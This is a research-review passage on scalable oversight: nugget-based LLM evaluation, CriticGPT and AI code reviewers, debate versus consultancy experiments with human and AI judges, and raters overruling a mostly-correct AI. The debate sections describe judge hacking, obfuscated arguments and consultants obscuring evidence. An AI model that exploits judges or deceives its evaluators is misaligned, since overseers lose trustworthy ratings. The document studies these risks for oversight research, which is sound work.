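Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes instead that people decide what a good answer must contain and the AI check which answers contain it. She argues that people who review an AI's ratings tend to approve them without much thought, and that people who rate long answers alone get tired and let their standards drift.

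In her method, an expert first reads several AI systems' answers to the same question, in random order and without the systems' names. The expert highlights important passages or writes notes, such as one about avocado farming attracting criminal groups in Mexico. A language model turns each note into a precise question, called a nugget, which the expert can edit. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model then finds the answers that match the nugget and quotes the matching passages, so the expert can reword a nugget that matches too much or too little. Finally, the model checks every answer against every nugget, and a program calculates the scores.

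People never see an AI's rating before forming their own view of what matters, so they can't copy it at that stage. But the AI can still influence them, because an expert who takes notes on AI answers may miss a fact that all the answers omit. At the end, the expert compares the ranking of the systems with their own impression and can change the weight of each type of nugget. If they keep adjusting the weights until the two agree, the ranking is no longer an independent check on that impression.

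The method saves the most work when many answers address the same question, because the expert writes the nuggets only once. It would save little on a set like Google DeepMind's 1,918 sentences, which came from answers to many different prompts. It is better at finding missing information than unexpected errors, since an answer can contain every required fact alongside a false statement that no nugget covers. Dietz describes a working prototype but no experiment with users, so nobody yet knows whether the method produces more accurate ratings than experts working alone or correcting an AI's ratings.

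## AI critiques for people who review code and text

Dietz has people decide what a good answer must contain and an AI system check for it. With critiques, the AI system instead points to a specific flaw, such as a missing fact in a summary or a bug in one line of a program, and the rater checks whether the flaw is real. The rater still has to judge the whole output, with no verdict to copy. Critiques can save effort only if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. This is often true of code, because a reviewer who knows where to look can run the program on an input that triggers the bug.

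*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), a study at OpenAI, tested language-model critiques of summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. Raters listed as many flaws in each summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. Raters who saw critiques could copy a critique into their list with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of those they copied.

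Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws than raters without them and took only slightly longer. For summaries the model had written, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Saunders and colleagues checked whether raters listed more flaws simply because they copied bad critiques. They had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 points. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, against 73% without. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with help, and these percentages imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The experiment had no gold label for the overall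 ratings, so it doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function only checked whether the file's path started with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a similarly named folder would also pass.

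Training had three steps:

1. **Insert.** Contractors edited code from ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. **Compare.** The same contractors scored several critiques of the altered code from 1 to 7. They judged whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, or contained invented problems or nitpicks (trivial complaints), and how good it was overall.
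3. **Optimize.** McAleese and colleagues trained the critic with RLHF, using a reward model that predicted the overall scores.

The inserted bugs made the scoring more reliable. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

For each piece of code, a search program then generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

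predicted score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also contain more false claims. The standard setting criticized about four passages.

### People, the critic and the two together

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques by people, by CriticGPT and by people who started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. The people were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors scored the critiques without knowing their source. The code contained either inserted bugs or natural ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had caught.

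People working alone wrote the least comprehensive critiques but invented the fewest problems. CriticGPT's critiques were much more comprehensive but contained many more invented problems. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with a rate of invented problems and nitpicks between those of people alone and CriticGPT alone.

The pair didn't beat both the contractor alone and CriticGPT alone at either finding real problems or avoiding invented ones, so it achieved complementarity only if both measures count. CriticGPT could invent fewer problems by writing shorter critiques, but then it also missed more real ones. McAleese and colleagues varied the length bonus to find the best trade-offs the model could reach alone, and the pair did better than these. This is probably because a shorter critique loses real problems along with false ones, while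 a person who checks each comment can delete mostly false ones. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, which would explain why the pair didn't find more real problems than the model.

Contractors' overall preferences do not show a benefit from adding a person to CriticGPT. On naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to human ones 60.4% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points.

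These comparisons measure the quality of critiques, but a developer needs accurate ratings. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a "flawless" answer a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. This comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The answers also had no gold labels, so some of the second raters may have accepted a false claim.

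Another experiment used a task with a known right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed every test and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues used an early critic without the search program, and they suspect that it could not spot the bugs in such hard problems. Still, this was their direct test of rating accuracy. Their broader case assumes that people who catch more bugs also give better ratings, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes mislabeled answers after seeing invented problems.

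### What a false alarm costs

In this invented example, 10 of every 100 files contain a bug, and a critic raises at most one flag per file. A lenient critic flags 80% of the files with bugs and 20% of the clean ones, while a strict critic flags 60% and 10%. A person who checks the lenient critic's flags keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones.

| Who reviews the files | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
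|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Strict critic | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Lenient critic, then a person | 7.2 | 3.6 | 67% |

The lenient critic correctly classifies 80% of the buggy files and 80% of the clean ones, but more than two-thirds of its flags are false because there are nine times as many clean files. If only 2 files in 100 had a bug, about 1 flag in 13 would be real. As code improves, a larger share of a critic's flags are false, which makes it more tiresome to use even if its error rates stay the same.

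The person's checking has the same effect as in the CriticGPT study. The pair finds slightly fewer bugs than the lenient critic but more than the strict one, and it raises fewer false alarms than either.

Whether the strict or the lenient critic is more useful depends on the cost of a missed bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and give a formula for the value of a comment:

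value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a caught bug saves 60 minutes, checking a flag takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 5, the lenient critic saves 8 × 60 − 26 × 10 − 18 × 5 = 130 minutes per 100 files. The strict critic saves 165. The lenient critic saves more time only if each caught bug saves more than about 78 minutes, because its 2 extra bugs come with 9 extra false alarms.

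Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They accept more false alarms from the automated checks they use to train coding models, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. Raters of training data fall between these cases. They can be paid to read every comment, but each false alarm they believe leads them to mislabel good code.

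### Acceptance of AI comments in code review

Most of the recent figures come from tools that comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging. These tools use much newer models than CriticGPT and often see the whole code base instead of a short excerpt. OpenAI's reviewer can also run code.

| Tool or setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
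| OpenAI | Comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | under 1% |
| Beko, an appliance maker | Comments resolved | 73.8% |
| GitHub projects, newcomers' code | Comments addressed | 16% |
| GitHub projects, most experienced contributors' code | Comments addressed | 3.3% |

None of these figures measures whether the comments were correct. The Beko figure comes from *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which warns that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a problem are three different outcomes. A developer can make a harmless but pointless change to satisfy the tool, or one that leaves the bug in place.

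The OpenAI and Anthropic figures look very different but could describe equally good tools. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that engineers "largely agree" with the findings, but it counts a finding as an error only if an engineer marks it as incorrect, which leaves out comments that engineers ignore. By that measure, the 47% of OpenAI's comments that led to no change might include very few errors.

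Acceptance rates can also understate how often the critic is right. Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title as the OpenAI paper, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. More than once, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and took an hour's work to find out it was right.

The GitHub figures come from *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which also found that developers more often acted on comments that were short or consisted largely of code. The paper suggests that developers could copy and paste from such comments. If so, acceptance partly measures how easy a comment is to apply. The gap between newcomers and experienced contributors is also ambiguous, since newcomers may make more real mistakes or may be less able to recognize a bad suggestion.

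In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts judged the content of AI reviews of ten pieces of code. They found some suggestions useful and others irrelevant or completely wrong, but the sample is too small to estimate an error rate.

It is also unclear how many more real bugs people catch with these tools. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its tool. These figures don't measure how many of the problems raised were real or would have been caught anyway. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which is closer to the outcome that matters, but they give no figures and had no comparison group.

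### Bugs that the critic misses

A reviewer can easily take a lack of critiques as approval of the whole output, even though critiques give no overall verdict. Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had begun to assume that code was safe to deploy once the AI reviewer had approved it. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by having its tool neither approve nor block pull requests, but an engineer can still treat a lack of comments as approval.

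How much harm a critic's missed bugs cause depends on whether reviewers keep searching for bugs themselves. Suppose a critic finds 80% of bugs and reviewers working alone find 50%, including half of those the critic misses. If reviewers search as carefully as before and accept every real bug the critic reports, together they find 90%. If they only check the critic's comments, they find at most 80%. With a critic that finds 40%, reviewers who only check its comments find at most 40%, less than the 50% they would have found alone.

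People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of the same 179 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people did, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. A person and an AI together could therefore find much more than either alone, but only if the person keeps searching independently. The paper leaves experiments with people and AI reviewing together to future work.

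One way to encourage reviewers to look for problems on their own is to show the AI's comments only when they ask for them, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forms of cognitive forcing. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared this arrangement with showing the comments at once, at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show which arrangement catches more bugs.

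In Google's coding agent Jules, a critic challenges every change before the agent finishes and the developer gets involved (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). This could spare people from checking for obvious errors, but the bugs that reach them will then tend to be those the critic missed.

An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. In its tests, the reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. The tests included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so they did not measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that both had missed.

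Human reviewers are writing fewer comments on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. The share of non-AI changes that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. People may be relying on AI reviewers, finding fewer problems, or facing more code than they can read carefully, but the comment counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

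A better test would check the code itself after the review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tests AI reviewers without humans by measuring whether the final program is correct, and separately counts the bugs the review fixed and the working programs it broke. Using the same measure on people with and without a critic would show the harm from both missed bugs and false alarms.

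## Arguments for both sides: debate before human judges

When a critic reports a bug that doesn't exist, the rater has to notice the mistake without help. Debate gives that task to a second AI system. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person, called the judge, decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer that may be wrong and the judge can ask it questions.

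In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both systems, and developers can train on the judge's decisions even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

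Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have decided wrongly after any earlier statement, but each reply supplies the missing fact. The debaters pick out the one line of argument that matters, so the judge doesn't need to hear everything about Alaska and Bali.

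### Why a short debate could settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. Let H be a judge who can quickly check simple things, and q a statement that may be true or false. H(q) = 1 means that the judge accepts q. A judge working alone can settle only questions simple enough for H(q) to be reliable. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form

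there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

where x is a proof that is hard to find but easy to check. With two opponents, the form becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here Alice wins only if she can make a statement x that survives every reply y Bob could give. Each extra round lets debate settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a limited amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

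Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must also be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half again. After about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

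The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues say researchers have to test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any real setting. Their experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Two AI debaters together revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

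### Arguments that did not help readers

Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to play the debaters. The questions were about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and each chose up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large for a wrong answer because it was harder to defend.

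The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. Some had only the story, others also had the quotations, and others had the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three sets of questions, which differed in how they had chosen the wrong answer:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy across the three sets |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
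| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

Judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. In a follow-up survey, judges who said they read the quotations had been significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. About a quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

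Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had responded to the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where writers added counter-arguments and judges could abstain or take up to five minutes to decide. With the story and quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not significant, and with only 16 judges the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no sign that adding one round of rebuttal makes the arguments helpful.

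### A story that the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but found the opposite, that debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the 2023 team gave three reasons for the difference: the debates were longer because they ended only when the judge chose, the judge could ask the debaters questions, and the judge could not read the story at all, while the debaters could. Because these changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

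The judge's inability to read the story is probably a large part of the explanation. Debaters in experiments of this kind can cite verified quotations, so the judge knows that the words are in the story. An honest debater can therefore win by quoting a decisive sentence. In consultancy, if the consultant leaves that sentence out, nobody else is there to quote it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

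In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judge but used language models as debaters. Debate again beat consultancy, with both human and AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage in such experiments weakens when the judge can see the story. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

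Irving and colleagues had already written that debaters can usefully reveal parts of a hidden source only if they can't lie about what it contains, as with the pixels in their own experiment. The successes with hidden stories therefore give developers some reason to show raters genuine quotations. They provide less evidence about disputes over what a quotation means, or about claims that no source can settle.

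Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. In these comparisons, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which answer it argues for. A real assistant is usually right more often, which favors one-sided help, as it did with ChatGPT's explanations and Google DeepMind's fact-checks. Even if debate beats a consultant that is right half the time, it may not beat one that is right 90% of the time, particularly if the judges know how often it is right.

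### Claims about COVID-19

Debate can also beat consultancy on tasks other than reading comprehension. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after reading arguments from AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Debate and consultancy differed most in their effects on people who had started with mainstream views. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. A lone consultant thus reduced accuracy most among people whose general views were sound. But most people have heard a lot about COVID-19, and developers also need to know what happens when judges are unfamiliar with the subject.

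### Debate on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested that case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, about ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim was that it had only funded exploratory research into them before deciding they were not viable.

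The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. Each defended its assigned claim in three turns of up to 100 words. They had no hidden text to quote from, so the judge could not verify anything they said. Carro and colleagues recruited human judges through Prolific and told them not to look anything up. After checks for attention and speed, 507 responses remained.

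Each judge first answered a general question on the topic, such as whether anyone had ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used the answers to include roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. Each judge then chose between the two specific claims, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy group, each judge questioned a single copy of the model, which defended either the true or the false claim.

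Two other groups read a debate and gave a second answer before discussing the claims with others. Until the discussion, they had done the same as the debate-only group, so their answers up to that point are further evidence. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy, and the share of all judges who changed from a right answer to a wrong one or from a wrong answer to a right one. The sizes of the two discussion groups are calculated from the published percentages.

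| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 13.3% | 17.1% |

In the debate-only group, the gain of 16 points was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). The gains in the two discussion groups were smaller and not individually significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points with a standard error of about 3. This is probably a better estimate than 16 points, because the debate-only group happened to start with unusually low accuracy and so had more mistakes to correct.

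Debate moved judges from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Across the three groups, about 35% of the judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while 16% of those who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, these rates were similar, at 41% and 44% respectively, as one would expect if consultants often persuaded judges of whichever claim they were defending.

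However, debate did not overcome false general beliefs. In the debate-only group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a false general belief about the topic, so most still chose the false claim. Among judges with a true general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

### How far the results go

Part of the gain could come from answering twice. People who are guessing may change their answers, which would tend to move a group that starts at 41% towards 50%. Carro and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading arguments. The consultancy group also answered twice and did not improve, but it started near 50%, so it is only a partial check. Guessing can't explain the combined figure of 59% after debate, which is clearly above chance.

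Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. After the arguments, the debate-only group was 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a standard error of about 8. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, which would be just significant in a single test. Using the combined gain from all three debate groups reduces the difference to 13 points, which is not significant.

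Debate also fell far short of complementarity. Carro and colleagues gave the same pairs of claims to five commercial AI models, which were right 85% to 93% of the time without seeing any debate. A developer would get much more accurate labels for these claims by asking one of the models. The experiment is useful as a stand-in for harder questions, where nobody knows whether to trust the AI's own answer.

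The false claims may not represent real errors well, though. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with a true or false view of the whole topic. In the debate about supersonic flights, one copy of Claude argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", while the other described the Concorde's passenger service. A mistake in an otherwise accurate chatbot answer would usually be narrower and might be harder to expose.

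Carro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They wrote the claims themselves and had no experts check them, and the claims depend on specialized knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. They also didn't include a group that saw documents or quotations without arguments. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate is better than the evidence that helped some of Google DeepMind's raters, who could also search the web.

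Another group of 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. People who judged the claim they had read about were right about as often, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers to related claims. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

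### Confidence and groups of judges

Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict their accuracy. In a pooled sample, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. A developer could use confidence to decide which human ratings to keep, much as hybridization uses the AI's confidence, but would need another source of labels for the rest.

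The same method could be risky with consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 although accuracy did not improve. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68. A consultant with no opponent to challenge it can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

Combining several judges helped a little more. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but after the debate the two voting methods differed by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence about whether weighting is worthwhile.

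Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, close to what the groups achieved.

Discussion made judges more confident without measurably improving their accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the claims in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, each person exchanged arguments with two AI models that had been told to defend opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. Separate votes cost less than discussion and don't inflate confidence in this way.

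### Results with AI judges

Three studies used AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved judgments of code and logic puzzles in three of five pairings of models, and that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was 62.1% when two models tried to settle their disagreement together, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

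These results may not carry over to people. The answer may already be in an AI judge's training data, in which case a debate adds little, whereas Carro and colleagues' human judges started near chance. Developers have also trained many models to answer questions directly, which is a different task from judging a debate. People have limited time and patience, and may give up on an argument that an AI judge would read to the end.

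### Does debate reward truth or persuasion?

A debater wins by convincing the judge, and Jiang and colleagues object that the most convincing argument may not be the honest one. Training could make this worse, because a system that learns from judges' decisions can learn to exploit any predictable weakness the judges have. Researchers call this judge hacking.

Parrish and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in human judges. In the one-turn experiment, every 10 extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for wrong answers were about as long as arguments for right ones, so length did not indicate which answer was right. A debater trained on these judges' decisions could learn to write longer arguments and add more quotations whether or not its answer was right.

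Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another concern is obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate. Debate doesn't help the judge with these if the honest debater can't find the flaw either.

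Defenders of debate can accept that both sides will become more persuasive, as long as the side defending the truth improves faster. Let t be the persuasiveness of the true side and f that of the false side, and suppose that

chance that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − f))

In this simple model, accuracy depends only on the gap between the two sides. An accuracy of 59%, as in Carro and colleagues' three debate groups, corresponds to a gap of about 0.36. If training adds 1 to both sides, accuracy stays at 59%. If it adds 1 to the true side and 0.5 to the false side, accuracy rises to about 70%. If those gains are swapped, accuracy falls by a similar amount.

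Khan and colleagues provide the main evidence that the true side can gain more. When they optimized debaters to be more persuasive, judges became more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues also found that training models to win debates improved the judge's accuracy, though their judge was an AI. Parrish and colleagues had two people rate a sample of the arguments from the two-turn experiment. Arguments for right answers scored higher on average, even though writers had more to gain from defending wrong ones.

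An AI system may also argue better for what it already believes. An earlier paper led by Carro, *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs* (2025), reports this for subjective questions. The effect would help judges reach the truth when the AI's belief is correct, but would strengthen the false side when it is wrong.

Khan and colleagues' result also comes from debates about a hidden story, where the true side usually has better quotations. Training a debater to be persuasive in that setting partly means training it to find and use those quotations, which favors the truth. Carro and colleagues removed that advantage but did not train their debaters to win. An experiment could test the reply where it is most in doubt by training debaters against human judges on claims without a decisive source and measuring accuracy as the debaters improve.

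## Evaluators who know that the AI is usually right

The consultants in most debate experiments defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas people who rate a real AI system can usually see its answer and know that the system is right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated the rating situation in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that an AI model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and tested whether simple forms of help let people catch its mistakes. The model gave its own best answer, a setup called open consultancy.

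### Why always accepting the answer is hard to beat

The simplest rule for someone in this position is to accept every answer, which makes the person exactly as accurate as the AI. On questions with two options, overruling the AI improves on this only if

(1 − p) × c > p × r

where p is the share of answers that the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the person rejects. This rearranges to

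c / r > p / (1 − p)

| How often the AI is right | How many times likelier a person must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one | Most right answers a person can reject, if they correct half the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |

When an AI is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who corrects half of its mistakes but rejects more than about one in 18 of its right answers is less accurate than one who always accepts its verdicts. On Google DeepMind's low-confidence sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, people could match its accuracy if they were about 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. This lower threshold is one reason human ratings could improve on the AI's there.

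If a person works out an answer independently and the AI disagrees, the person's answer is the more likely one only if their own chance of being right is higher than p, the AI's accuracy. They should overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time only when they are more than 90% sure.

Deferring to a good AI is therefore often sensible for raters who want the right answer, but raters who always defer add nothing to the AI's ratings.

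### Questioning GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban

For the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine, and one on which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, an invented language. Few participants were likely to know the answers. GPT-3.5 had answered the questions beforehand and got exactly three of each person's four right.

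Participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without searching the web, and revised their estimates. A tutorial suggested tactics such as restarting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. A randomly chosen half of the participants also read an argument by GPT-3.5 for each of the two options before the conversation.

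People were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers (p = 0.003). Those who had also read both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and neither did a possible £6 bonus that half of the participants knew about.

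Each person faced one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly. Together with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that people were right on about 82% of the questions that the model had got right. They were thus about twice as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, when they needed to be three times as likely. (The scoring was slightly harsh, because it counted anyone who stayed at exactly 50% as wrong.)

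Even the figure of 72 overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of these cases, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants found nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seem to have picked the right option by mistake. That leaves 40 people, or 21% of the 192, who noticed contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives people competently.

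Reading both arguments helped when GPT-3.5 was wrong (p < 0.001). If the two groups did equally well when it was right, the overall scores imply that people corrected about 30% of its wrong answers without the arguments and 46% with them. Si and colleagues also found that two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance, but their participants were clearly less accurate with them when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that drop in accuracy.

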